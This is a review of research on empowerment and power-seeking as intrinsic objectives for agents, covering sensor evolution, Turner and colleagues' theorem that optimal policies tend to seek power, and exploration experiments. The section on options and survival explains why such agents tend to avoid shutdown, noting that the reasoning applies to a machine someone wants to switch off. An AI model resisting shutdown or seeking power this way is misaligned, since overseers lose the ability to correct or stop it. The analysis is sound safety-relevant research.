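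The second scenario used empowerment to evolve a sensor. A source at the centre of an endless grid sent out a signal that weakened with the square of the distance. The agent could stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. Its sensor had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around its body and reported only which detector received the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors at random and kept the five best sensors in each generation. A sensor's score was the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty for every detector.

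The best sensor design depended on the agent's distance from the source. Up to 11 cells away, the detectors formed a compact cluster that registered the agent's position relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, they formed an arc that registered only the source's direction. Arcs had already appeared in populations closer in, but they scored lower there. Selection for empowerment thus replaced one kind of sensor with another as conditions changed, although nobody had specified either kind. When the researchers fixed the sensor and evolved the agent's movements instead, many different designs had the same empowerment, so empowerment guided evolution much less.

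The third scenario used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog lying on a desk. Every two seconds it tilted its head to a random angle and took a reading from an infrared distance sensor. Sometimes somebody put a book in front of it. The book changed how head movements affected the sensor, so the robot had more empowerment if it knew whether the book was there. The researchers evolved a memory with only two states, scoring it by how much it raised the robot's empowerment. Where knowing whether the book was there made a significant difference, the best memories generally gave the robot nearly as much empowerment as that knowledge would have. The robot found a relevant feature of its surroundings from its own data, although the researchers had arranged for the book to be the only thing that mattered.

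These experiments support the claim that empowerment gives quick and usable feedback. They do not test the premise the argument depends on, that empowerment goes together with survival, because none of the agents could die. In the sensor experiment, empowerment was the score that decided which designs reproduced, so the result shows that selection for empowerment can produce sensible sensors. It does not show whether selection for survival produces empowered organisms. Salge and colleagues describe a suitable test, which is to evolve agents for some other objective and measure whether their empowerment rises. They also acknowledge that the work up to 2013 was not conclusive.

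In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely that organisms measure empowerment directly. They suggest, without proposing a biological mechanism, that something like it may have guided evolution towards useful senses and behaviours, and that specific drives such as hunger and pain avoidance later took its place.

### Preparing for an unknown goal

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge and colleagues use this example to introduce preparedness, which is the most direct reason for an agent without a task to keep its options open. The strength of this reason depends on which tasks are likely to come.

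Suppose an agent will receive one of 16 possible goals and has to choose now where to wait for it. From a hall it could achieve 8 of them. From a closet it could achieve 2 others. It won't have time to move from one to the other after the goal arrives. If each goal corresponds to one outcome that the agent can reliably bring about and perceive, it has three bits of empowerment in the hall and one bit in the closet. Its chance of success in place $x$ is

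$$P(\text{success} \mid x) = \sum_{g \in G(x)} p(g)$$

where $G(x)$ is the set of goals it can achieve from there and $p(g)$ is the probability of receiving goal $g$. With all goals equally likely, the hall wins by 50% to 12.5%.

Now suppose that one of the closet's goals has a probability of 90% and the other 15 goals share the remaining 10% equally. The agent then has a 90.7% chance of being able to reach its goal from the closet, compared with 5.3% from the other place. The empowerment values are the same as before, because channel capacity doesn't depend on which outcomes anybody is likely to want. The closet is better whenever the favoured goal's probability is above 7/22, or about 32%.

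Unequal stakes have a similar effect. If all 16 goals are equally likely but one of the closet's goals is worth ten times as much as any other, the hall has an expected value of 8/16 and the closet 11/16.

The preparedness argument therefore assumes that the goals the agent can achieve only from the less empowered place are not so likely or so valuable that they outweigh the larger number it can achieve from the more empowered one. This holds if all goals are equally likely and equally valuable. The assumption is unnecessary when the more empowered state offers everything the other does and more, which is nearly true of the upright pole. Klyubin and colleagues call a highly empowered state "a good a priori guess" for where to start when a goal suddenly emerges. In cases like the hall and the closet it is a guess, because the agent could turn out to need something only the closet offers.

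### What most goals have in common

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same question for agents that already have a goal, by studying which actions would be best for most goals. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states and actions in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives later rewards less weight.

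"Most" here refers to a count over every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal compared with another if, for any reward function, it is the better choice in at least as many of these shuffles.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the right branch contains an exact copy of everything on the left, plus at least one extra possibility. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left states with those of their copies on the right makes right strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left. If an extra possibility is also uniquely best for some reward function, then some sets of reward functions closed under this swap have more members that favour right than left, and none has more that favour left.

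The theorem has demanding conditions. Every course of events on the left must have a counterpart on the right with the same probabilities. No third action at the fork may lead into either branch. The separate claim that going right also leads to more power requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after going left. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries as hard to satisfy. They also prove a more widely applicable version for agents that care only about average reward over an unlimited future. That version compares only the states or cycles in which an agent can end up, not how it gets there.

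The hall and the closet meet the requirement for a copy, since each of the closet's two goals can be paired with one of the hall's eight. There are 16 ways to give one goal a probability of 90% and divide the remaining 10% equally among the others. The closet is better in the two cases where the likely goal is one of its own. The hall is better in the other 14. In eight of those it offers the likely goal, and in the other six neither place does, but the hall offers more of the unlikely ones.

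This result strengthens the case for preparedness, which no longer depends on every goal being equally likely. But a count of 14 to 2 is useful to an agent only if it has no reason to think it is in one of the two exceptional cases. Turner and colleagues note that some reward functions are more likely in practice than others. For example, an agent in a kitchen has good reason to expect goals that involve food and should prepare for those.

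### Average value and channel capacity

The power in the theorem is a different quantity from empowerment. Turner and colleagues write it in capitals and define it as the average value that an agent could achieve over a distribution of goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the starting state, because the agent can't control where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

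For example, suppose each of the hall's eight outcomes is a room that the agent can reach in one step and then never leaves. Every room has a random reward between 0 and 1. With $k$ rooms to choose from, the best one has an average reward of $k/(k+1)$, so POWER is 8/9 (about 0.89) in the hall and 2/3 (about 0.67) in the closet. Doubling the number of rooms in the hall would add one bit of empowerment but raise POWER only from 0.89 to 0.94, because the eight new rooms seldom improve much on the best of the first eight.

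POWER also depends on $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts nearly all the reward on one of the closet's rooms, the closet has more POWER than the hall, although it still has less empowerment.

The two measures also treat time differently. Empowerment, in its usual form, counts what the agent senses at the end of a fixed number of steps, while POWER includes rewards along the way. For example, a building might have two rooms and two exits. In one version each room leads to its own exit, and in another each room leads to both. An agent entering either version can reach two exits, so it has one bit of empowerment over two steps. But it can choose its room and its exit independently only in the second version, so an agent that may care about both has more POWER there. Turner and colleagues give a similar example and suggest that measuring capacity over whole paths might correct for this difference.

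An action that leads to more POWER isn't always better. In one of the paper's small worlds, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, where the agent can still choose among three final states. Going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, where it can choose between only two of them. When the rewards are independent and random, north-east is optimal two times out of three. An agent that already knows its goal should go north only if the third final state is the best, because north is a detour to the other two.

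Both measures can also exaggerate what a real agent could do. A person doesn't have the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues give the example of a state with an astronomical number of actions, all but two of which lead to the same result. The other two each lead to a different result, but no agent would find them by trial and error. They therefore propose a version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows. Channel capacity calculated from the true dynamics also has this problem, since it counts all three results as within reach.

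The theorem applies to optimal policies in worlds where the agent can see the full state. Turner and colleagues later added a comment to the paper's record that such policies can be "qualitatively divorced" from those that real systems learn. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the work to a range of ways of making decisions, from optimal to random, and found that many of them favour power without being optimal.

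### Options and survival

For Salge and colleagues, losing all empowerment amounts to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment naturally tries to avoid dying. For example, the agent in the lava maze walled itself in even though it got no reward for surviving.

The theorem supports this argument too. An agent that dies or shuts down enters a state it can never leave, while one that stays alive can usually end up in many others. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost will kill the player if it goes left, while going elsewhere leaves thousands of other final situations open. For any reward function over the game's states, most ways of shuffling the rewards among those states make it better on average not to go left, except those that give the "game over" screen a high enough reward. Researchers have treated the result as a warning because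 the same reasoning applies to a machine that somebody wants to switch off.

But an agent can avoid only the deaths that its model predicts within its horizon. A poison that takes effect after twenty steps doesn't affect the choices of an agent that looks eleven steps ahead, unless the poison weakens the agent sooner. Zero empowerment also doesn't always mean death. The pole-balancing agent has zero bits of empowerment once the pole passes the critical angle, although the cart still works.

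An agent may also risk its life for a large enough gain. Suppose it has 3 bits of empowerment on one side of a gap and would have 5 bits on the other, with a 30% chance of a fatal fall if it jumps. The expected value of jumping is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 bits, more than the 3 bits it has by staying, so under the greedy rule it jumps. Planning further ahead doesn't necessarily change this choice, because the same ratio applies if the agent adds up its empowerment over many later steps. An agent driven by empowerment has a reason to avoid death, but it doesn't put survival above everything else.

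Staying alive also takes particular activities, such as finding food. Klyubin and colleagues argue that empowerment covers these too, if the system has to sustain itself and the horizon is long enough. Catenacci Volpi and Polani argue in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that survival forces organisms to do things that empowerment cannot express and that require explicit goals. The disagreement is partly about what an agent can calculate. An organism that could predict its whole future might see that a meal will preserve its options, but one that looks only a few steps ahead needs hunger to make it eat.

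### Options that an agent never uses

An option is worth keeping only if somebody may use it. An agent that always moves to where it has the most options, and never gives any up to achieve something, is like a person who saves money all their life and buys nothing. The preparedness argument does not justify this behavior, because it justifies keeping options only for the sake of later goals. This objection is decisive against making empowerment an agent's only objective permanently. An agent that treats empowerment as a default, or as one term in a larger objective, does use its options. The question is then how much reward it should give up to keep them.

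Leibfried and colleagues put reward and empowerment into a single equation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Their version adds a term for the agent's influence:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi,\, q} \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha R(s,a) + \beta \log \frac{q(a \mid s', s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

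Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $q$ is a decoder like the one Mohamed and Rezende used, applied to one action at a time. With a perfect decoder, the logarithm averages to the mutual information between the action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much reward and influence count, respectively. Because the equation adds up the influence of single actions over time, the agent doesn't have to evaluate long action sequences. For any bounded reward, the equation provably has exactly one solution, and repeated calculation converges to it.

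A choice between two doors shows what the additional term does. One door gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and they lead to different rooms with equally good prospects. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1$ and natural logarithms, the agent takes the better door about 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, this rises to about 99%. If both doors led to the same room, the agent would always take the better one, because varying its choice would no longer affect the next state.

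This agent uses its options, even some that bring less reward, because the added term is effective empowerment, the influence it actually exerts. Leibfried and colleagues also describe a second method that is closer to keeping options open. The agent first learns a policy for empowerment alone, then receives the influence available in each state as a bonus on top of its reward. It can then seek out states with many options without having to vary its actions once it reaches them.

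Catenacci Volpi and Polani set a minimum for reward and maximise empowerment within it. Goal-directed empowerment over $h$ steps is

$$\max_{p(a^h \mid s)} I(A^h; S_{t+h} \mid s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, A^h)\right] \geq \bar{Q}_s$$

$Q(s, a^h)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it performs the sequence $a^h$ and then behaves optimally, and $\bar{Q}_s$ is the lowest average of this reward it will accept. Under this constraint, sequences that take the agent far from its goal count for less, so the measure shows how many options it still has while pursuing the goal. In practice, a single parameter, $\mu$, controls how much weight the goal gets. At $\mu = 0$ the agent ignores the goal, and at high values it pursues little else.

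They measured how much reward an agent gives up to keep its options open in a grid of 9 by 9 cells, where it lost one unit of reward for every step until it reached its goal. At $\mu = 0$, the agent had an average of 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment. The action sequences behind that figure would have lost it 1.78 units compared with the best policy, the equivalent of nearly two extra steps. As $\mu$ rose, both numbers fell towards zero. A few cells kept about 0.4 bits even at a very high $\mu$, because several routes from there were almost equally good, so the agent could keep some options while giving up almost no reward.

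In another of their worlds, the goal was beyond a narrow tunnel, and the objection applied exactly. At $\mu = 0.03$, the agent stopped at the entrance, because the tunnel would have limited its movements and the way around was long. At $\mu = 0.04$, it went one cell in and stopped again. It went through and reached the goal only at a higher setting, $\mu = 0.17$. An agent with too strong a preference for options can therefore fail at a task it knows about and is able to do.

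Catenacci Volpi and Polani reply that an agent keeps its options open so it can give them up later, when it gets a new task. In a world with two goals, their agents followed a route that kept both within reach and chose between them only where the paths divided. They also tested whether having more options helps when a goal changes. One agent took the shortest route through a tunnel, and the other a longer route with more options. After five to eight steps, the goal jumped to a random cell, and both agents headed for it. Over 10,000 runs, the agent with more options did no worse after the change and perhaps slightly better.

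That benefit is small, even though the conditions favoured it. The new goal was equally likely to appear anywhere, the same assumption that made the hall better than the closet. The researchers also counted reward only after the goal changed, so the comparison left out the reward an agent would have lost by taking the longer route if the original goal had not moved.

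## Does seeking empowerment make an agent learn?

An agent calculates its empowerment from a model of what its actions do, but an agent that is still learning does not have this model yet. In 2010 Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that earlier work on empowerment had assumed accurate models. He also argued that empowerment gives an agent no reason to acquire one, because maximising empowerment does not imply maximising information gain, the amount by which new observations improve the agent's model. Salge and colleagues later speculated that empowerment might give an agent such a reason, since the agent needs an accurate model to control what it will sense. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) describes this disagreement and reports a test of it.

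Researchers who say that empowerment helps an agent learn may mean that the agent reaches states where it has a lot of control, that it acquires an accurate model, or that it does better on tasks it is given later. None of these guarantees the others. A passenger who sits in a pilot's seat without knowing what the switches do has reached a highly controllable state but lacks an accurate model. An engineer who has memorised the manual has an accurate model but may be nowhere near an aircraft. Neither has an advantage on a later task unrelated to flying, such as cooking.

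### Possibilities the agent has not discovered

Suppose an agent lives in a corner with a reliable light switch, which gives it one bit of one-step empowerment. Next door is a workshop with four levers, each of which lights a different lamp. The agent would have two bits there, but it has never pulled a lever. It initially assumes that each lever is equally likely to light any of the four lamps. It learns about each lever separately, and takes one trial as enough to establish what a lever does. Before the first trial, it predicts the same probabilities for all four levers, so it estimates its empowerment in the workshop at zero.

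| Levers tried | Estimated empowerment in the workshop |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 0.56 bits |
| 2 | 1.09 bits |
| 3 | 1.59 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits |

The workshop's estimated empowerment exceeds the corner's only after the agent has tried two levers, and under the greedy rule it has no reason to try even one. It stays in the corner with its light switch and never collects the data that would correct its estimate for the workshop.

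An agent that overestimates its empowerment in a place tends to correct the error. If the levers lit lamps at random, the agent might try each lever once, see four different lamps and estimate its empowerment in the workshop at two bits. It would then go there, pull more levers and discover its mistake. But an agent that underestimates its empowerment in a place stays away, so the error can last indefinitely. Gregor and colleagues had this problem when their agents avoided unfamiliar states.

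### Learning the model while acting

One response is to let the agent improve its model as it acts. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, did this for systems whose states are continuous quantities such as angles and speeds. Their agent used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts an action's result from its results in similar states and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent then estimated empowerment from random samples of the predicted results.

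They applied the method to standard control problems, including a pendulum, a bicycle and the acrobot (a two-link arm with a motor only at the middle joint). Agents driven by empowerment tended towards the upright, unstable positions that engineers usually set as goals. The researchers also used empowerment to guide an agent that had to learn its model online.

These problems suit the method because their dynamics are smooth. A pendulum at 31 degrees behaves almost exactly like one at 30 degrees, so the agent can judge states it has never visited. In the workshop, by contrast, the agent learns nothing about one lever by trying another. The agent also learns most about the states it reaches while seeking empowerment, and its model may remain poor elsewhere.

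### Rewarding a better estimate

*Exploration via Empowerment Gain* proposes rewarding an agent for improving its empowerment estimator. Such an "empowerment gain" improves the estimate but doesn't necessarily increase the agent's actual control. The paper argues that this single reward combines novelty, surprise and learning progress. In simple grid worlds, the agent still had an incentive to explore the whole space, but it concentrated on areas where it estimated it had more influence and avoided traps and very random areas.

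Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested a related reward that they call Empowerment Progress:

$$r(s) = \hat{\mathfrak{E}}_{\text{now}}(s) - \hat{\mathfrak{E}}_{\text{slow}}(s)$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak{E}}_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's current estimate for state $s$, and $\hat{\mathfrak{E}}_{\text{slow}}$ is the estimate from a slower-changing copy of the estimator. In the workshop, the first lever would raise the estimate by 0.56 bits, while the familiar switch would add nothing. Once the agent knew all four levers, the slow copy would catch up and the reward would disappear, so the agent would look for something else to learn. The reward arrives only after the estimate has changed, so the agent still has to pull the first lever by chance or predict that pulling it will be rewarded.

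A higher estimate is not always more accurate. When the agent that credited random levers with two bits learns that they are random, its estimator improves but its estimate falls to zero, so Empowerment Progress penalises it. Keller and colleagues caution that their score measures changes in estimated capacity and does not guarantee that the agent's real control has increased.

### Seeking variety instead of control

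Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose a different objective in *Complex Behavior from Intrinsic Motivation to Occupy Future Action-State Path Space*. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to make its future paths of actions and states as varied as possible. At each step it earns

$$\alpha H(A \mid s) + \beta H(S' \mid s, A)$$

where the first term is the variety of its actions in state $s$, the second is the uncertainty about the next state $S'$ once it has chosen an action, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these amounts over time.

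For one step, mutual information is $H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid s, A)$. Uncertainty about the result of an action therefore counts against an empowerment agent but in favour of an occupancy agent. The workshop and a room with two buttons, each of which lights one of four lamps at random, illustrate the difference when both weights are 1:

| Situation | Variety of actions | Uncertainty about the result | Occupancy reward | Empowerment |
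|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, all levers known | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Workshop, no lever tried | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Two random buttons | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The second row uses the agent's own untrained model. An empowerment agent stays away from the workshop because it doesn't know what the levers do. An occupancy agent is drawn there for the same reason, and then learns what they do. But the occupancy agent also prefers the random buttons to the levers it knows, and further practice doesn't change that, because its reward contains no term for the accuracy of its model.

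Occupancy agents and empowerment agents both have a reason to avoid death, but they behave differently while alive. In the pole-balancing task, the occupancy agents moved about widely while keeping the pole from falling, whereas an empowerment agent stayed close to the balanced position. An agent that moves around more usually collects more varied data, which helps it learn if the variety doesn't come from noise.

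### Direct tests against curiosity

In this literature, curiosity usually means a reward for novelty, prediction error or information gain. Massari and colleagues compared a curious agent, an empowerment-inspired agent and a baseline agent trained with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning method. All three received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

The curious agent compressed each observation with a neural network and earned a bonus when the network handled it badly, which is a sign of novelty. The empowerment-inspired agent used two predictors of the next observation, only one of which knew the agent's action. Its bonus was

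$$r = L(s_t) - L(s_t, a_t)$$

where each $L$ is the error of a predictor with the inputs in brackets. The bonus is large when knowing the action makes the next observation much easier to predict. Under three simplifying assumptions, maximising it also raises the influence that the agent's actions have over the next step. It is thus an approximate measure of effective empowerment, and the agent doesn't calculate a capacity.

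Each agent ran ten times in three small grid worlds. In MultiRoom, the agent had to pass through three rooms with closed doors. In DoorKey, it had to find a key and unlock a door. In KeyCorridor, it had to open one door to find the key for another and then pick up a ball. The table gives the average number of time steps before an agent first solved eight episodes in a row. A run in which the agent never did this counted as 10 million steps.

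| | A2C baseline | Curious agent | Empowerment-inspired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| DoorKey | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| KeyCorridor | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

In MultiRoom both bonuses helped greatly, and curiosity helped more. In DoorKey the differences became statistically significant only after the researchers removed one run in which both the baseline and the empowerment-inspired agent had failed. The curious agent was then faster than the other two. In KeyCorridor the empowerment-inspired agent was the fastest, but its advantage over the baseline is uncertain. The reported p-value is 0.041 from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The researchers chose the direction of their one-sided tests after looking at the training curves, which makes the tests too lenient.

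The experiment is evidence that a bonus for influence can help an agent find a rare reward. It did not test whether the agent had learned a better model of its world, and the agent never had to do a different task afterwards.

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) removed the task reward during exploration. Its main grid world contained walls, ice where moves had random results, and lava that killed the agent. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a narrow gap between walls and lava to reach the rest of the grid. The first version of the agent knew its position and direction and learned the results of its actions by counting. It ran five times with each objective, for 10,000 steps per run.

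The agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it often slid into the lava and died because it kept trying to predict the ice. The empowerment agent stayed where it started and never died. An agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the world and discovered more states per death.

The empowerment agent's model began with all results equally likely, so the agent undervalued places it had not tried, just as in the workshop. But its one-step horizon would have kept it at home even with a perfect model. It could turn left, turn right or move forward, and these actions have three different results in every ordinary cell, even in front of a wall, where moving forward leaves the state unchanged. One-step empowerment is therefore log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits wherever there is no ice or lava. Three actions can never give more, so the agent had nothing to gain by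 leaving, and we can infer little from this result about agents with longer horizons.

The second version used DreamerV3, a system that learns a compressed model of its world from images and trains its policy on imagined experience. With empowerment as its reward, it explored all of the corner room in a million steps but still did not get through the gap. Calculating the exact capacity required too much computation, so the researchers measured the influence of random actions instead.

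The researchers then trained DreamerV3 agents in four simpler kinds of world, without task rewards, and tested them on new layouts with only a task reward. Novelty and information gain prepared agents better for deterministic worlds, while empowerment prepared them better for random ones. In deterministic worlds, the empowerment agents settled into what the researchers call a "comfort zone", far from obstacles or near the start. In random worlds, they had to keep moving to stay in control, and this gave them more varied experience. Agents that sought information gain got stuck watching walls that moved at random. In theory, information gain should ignore unlearnable randomness, but the estimate these agents used did not distinguish it from what they had not yet learned.

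Combining empowerment with information gain generally worked at least as well as either objective alone. This fits the workshop example, where information gain gives the agent a reason to pull the first lever and empowerment gives it a reason to prefer levers that work.

### Potential and effective empowerment at a larger scale

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained agents with horizons far beyond one step. Their method combines potential and effective empowerment, and measures both with skills instead of fixed action sequences. A skill is a closed-loop policy with a label $z$, and a single neural network produces different behaviour for different labels. The two quantities are

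$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0), \qquad \mathfrak{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{\pi} \mathfrak{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, s_0)$$

where $\pi$ is a set of skills, $s_0$ is the state where a skill begins, and $S_+$ is the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely. Potential empowerment is thus the effective empowerment of the best possible set of skills.

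The method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together:

1. The potential policy acts for 100 steps and tries to reach a state with high empowerment.
2. The skill policy takes over from there. It draws a random label $z$ and follows that skill for 300 steps in the robot simulations and up to 900 in Crafter.
3. A classifier looks at the state where the skill began and at later states, and estimates how likely each label is. The skill policy earns a reward of $\log \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s')}{p(z)}$, where $q$ is the classifier's probability for the true label and $p$ is the probability of drawing it.
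4. The agent averages the expected reward of eight random skills. This average is its estimate of empowerment in $s_0$, and the potential policy receives it as a reward.

With eight equally likely skills, the reward would be log₂ 8 = 3 bits if the classifier always identified the right one, and zero if it could only guess. The average reward is a lower bound on potential empowerment, as with Mohamed and Rezende's decoder.

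The empowerment estimate still leaves out possibilities that no skill has yet exploited. SEE reduces this problem by practising skills wherever the potential policy reaches, so the estimate can improve there. When the two policies were trained separately from the same starting states, the potential policy no longer reached the middle of the ant's arena or the blocks in a robot gripper task.

The complete method worked in both tasks. In the gripper task, the agent had to influence the positions of three blocks. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and waited there, and the skills then knocked them in different directions. The researchers compared SEE with Mohamed and Rezende's method and with LatentGCE, which learns a simplified model of the dynamics whose capacity has an exact formula. Neither of these methods kept the gripper close to the blocks. In the arena, the ant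 barely moved with either one, and when it reached the ball using LatentGCE, it kicked the ball into a corner, where it would have less control over the ball. No complete version of either method was public, so the researchers had to write much of the code themselves, and weak implementations may account for part of the gap.

In Crafter, the agents also built shelters from plants and crafting tables and learned to dodge or kill enemies. An agent rewarded only for each step it stayed alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting. This comparison shows that a preference for control over the inventory leads to crafting that a drive to survive does not produce alone. The examples of building come from selected episodes, although there were some in each of the five training runs.

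The 7 to 8 achievements per run cover both policies, so they do not measure potential empowerment alone. The earlier result that SEE beat came from another paper, and the researchers did not run their two empowerment baselines in Crafter. To train its classifier, SEE also copied game states and tried extra skills from the copies, which a robot in the physical world cannot do. These trials added 0.9 simulated steps for every step in the official count.

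In some tests of SEE's design, estimated empowerment and useful behaviour did not go together. One version of the skill reward produced more than nine achievements, but its estimates were no longer lower bounds on empowerment. A more flexible classifier produced higher estimates for the ant than the standard one, but the ant behaved worse. In the ball task, the ball visited 280 of 576 cells with the flexible classifier and 539 with the standard one. A flexible classifier can recognise skills from tiny movements that make no practical difference. The researchers therefore added noise to the states in the robot tasks so that only large enough effects would count.

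Ji and colleagues showed that agents can learn to reach controllable states in large simulated worlds and then use the control they have there. But SEE does not learn a general model that predicts the next state, and the researchers did not give the trained agents new tasks. Their proof that the estimate keeps improving also assumes a perfect classifier, which no real system has.

### Experience that helps with later tasks

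*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) made an early comparison of objectives without training agents on them. It calculated what each objective would have awarded seven agents, using recordings of them in three Atari games and Minecraft. Empowerment, information gain and the variety of observations all correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than with the task reward. The method took little compute, but a correlation in recorded behaviour doesn't show what an agent would do if it maximised the objective.

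Keller and colleagues used the DreamerV3 framework to train agents on 24 objectives and tested how useful the resulting models were for later tasks. An objective could influence the model only through the experience the agent collected. In a "zero-shot" test, the agent learned a task inside its finished model, without practising the task in the environment.

The researchers divided the objectives into three families. Curiosity objectives reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress; entropy objectives reward rarely visited states; and competency objectives include empowerment and the discovery of distinguishable skills. On 25 movement tasks where the agents sensed their own bodies directly, many methods did as well as agents trained on the task itself. In Crafter, a harder test where the agents had only images and explored for 5 million steps, the best curiosity method reached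 51% of the score of a task-trained agent. Many of the competency and entropy methods did no better than random exploration.

The agents could also practise the new task. After 500,000 steps of practice in Crafter, an agent that had already explored with a curiosity method called Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch. Never Give Up rewards states that are new both within the current episode and over the agent's lifetime. An agent starting from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8, but this comparison leaves out the 5 million steps the other agent had spent exploring.

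For an overall comparison, the researchers ranked all 24 objectives in six settings and converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100. The best four methods in each family averaged 83 for curiosity, 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. The researchers used the same results to choose these methods and the type of world model for each family, so the averages may not predict results in other experiments.

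The low score for competency is only indirect evidence about empowerment, because just four of the family's eleven objectives were versions of empowerment, and all four measured it over a single step. One version measured how much an action improved the prediction of the next state, without searching for the best distribution of actions. Keller and colleagues suspect that competency methods in general struggle with images because they rely on approximate estimates of mutual information.

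SEE's success in Crafter conflicts with this result less than it seems to, because the experiments differed. SEE used long skills and a list of game variables instead of images, measured control over the inventory alone, and trained for at least a billion steps. It was also evaluated on what its agents could do while pursuing empowerment, whereas Keller and colleagues tested how useful their agents' experience was for another purpose. Nobody has yet tested SEE this way. On present evidence, curiosity is the better choice for an agent that has to build a model for later tasks from limited experience.

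### How people choose what to control

Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that empowerment and causal learning support each other. They start from the interventionist account that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, so an agent looking for actions that reliably change what happens is also looking for causes. By "empowerment gain" they mean an increase in empowerment itself, which can come from understanding the world better or from changing it, for example by building a machine.

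They go further and claim that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that more empowerment leads to a more accurate model. This does not follow from the 2005 definition. Channel capacity depends on the agent's body and its world, so pulling the levers in the workshop reveals two bits of empowerment that the agent already had. Learning can also lower the agent's estimate of its empowerment, as when it finds out that the levers are random. Nor does more empowerment always improve the model, since an ant that walks to the middle of its arena gains control without necessarily understanding anything better. The claim is more plausible as a tendency, because knowledge lets an agent use control it already has, and trying to control things produces informative experiments.

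To test people's sensitivity to control, the researchers showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. The user put a star into a small, medium or large slot. The results follow directly from the definition of mutual information if the user tries the slots equally often:

| Machine | What comes out | Influence of the slot on the star's size |
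|---|---|---|
| Controllable only | The same size from every slot | 0 bits |
| Controllable and variable | A size that matches the slot | 1.58 bits |
| Variable only | A random size | 0 bits |

Participants then had to produce something new. When asked to make an extra small star, 46% of children and 81% of adults picked the new extra small slot on the machine whose output sizes matched its slots. The researchers took the chance rate to be one in three. When asked to make hats of particular sizes, children chose a suitable slot 56% of the time and adults 87%.

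In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine let participants control a star's size but varied its brightness at random, and the other did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults chose the one that let them control size. They could tell which feature responded to their actions and ignore the one that changed at random.

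These results show that people notice controllable variation and use it when they act. They don't show that people want control for its own sake, because the participants had been given goals, and wanting a small hat is enough reason to choose a machine that can make one. The first study came closest to removing the task when it asked participants which machine they would keep to play with. For play, 59% of adults chose the machine that was both controllable and variable, compared with 75% for work. Only 31% of children chose it for play, and their choices were spread almost evenly over the three machines. Both groups chose the random machine more often for play than for work. Empowerment alone does not predict that shift, since the random machine gives its user no influence over the size of the star.

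Older experiments with infants bear more directly on whether control is rewarding in itself. Yiu and colleagues describe studies in which babies as young as three months learned to move a mobile by kicking a foot tied to it with a ribbon. In these and similar studies, infants kept acting after they had largely stopped looking at the result, except for a brief glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when their actions produced the effect, but not when it happened independently of them. A wish to see the mobile move doesn't easily explain this behaviour, nor does a wish for new information, since the infants already knew what kicking did. The behaviour suggests that infants enjoy control, but they also have many other drives, so an artificial agent with only this one might not learn as they do.

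## Can an agent have control and still be changed by what it observes?

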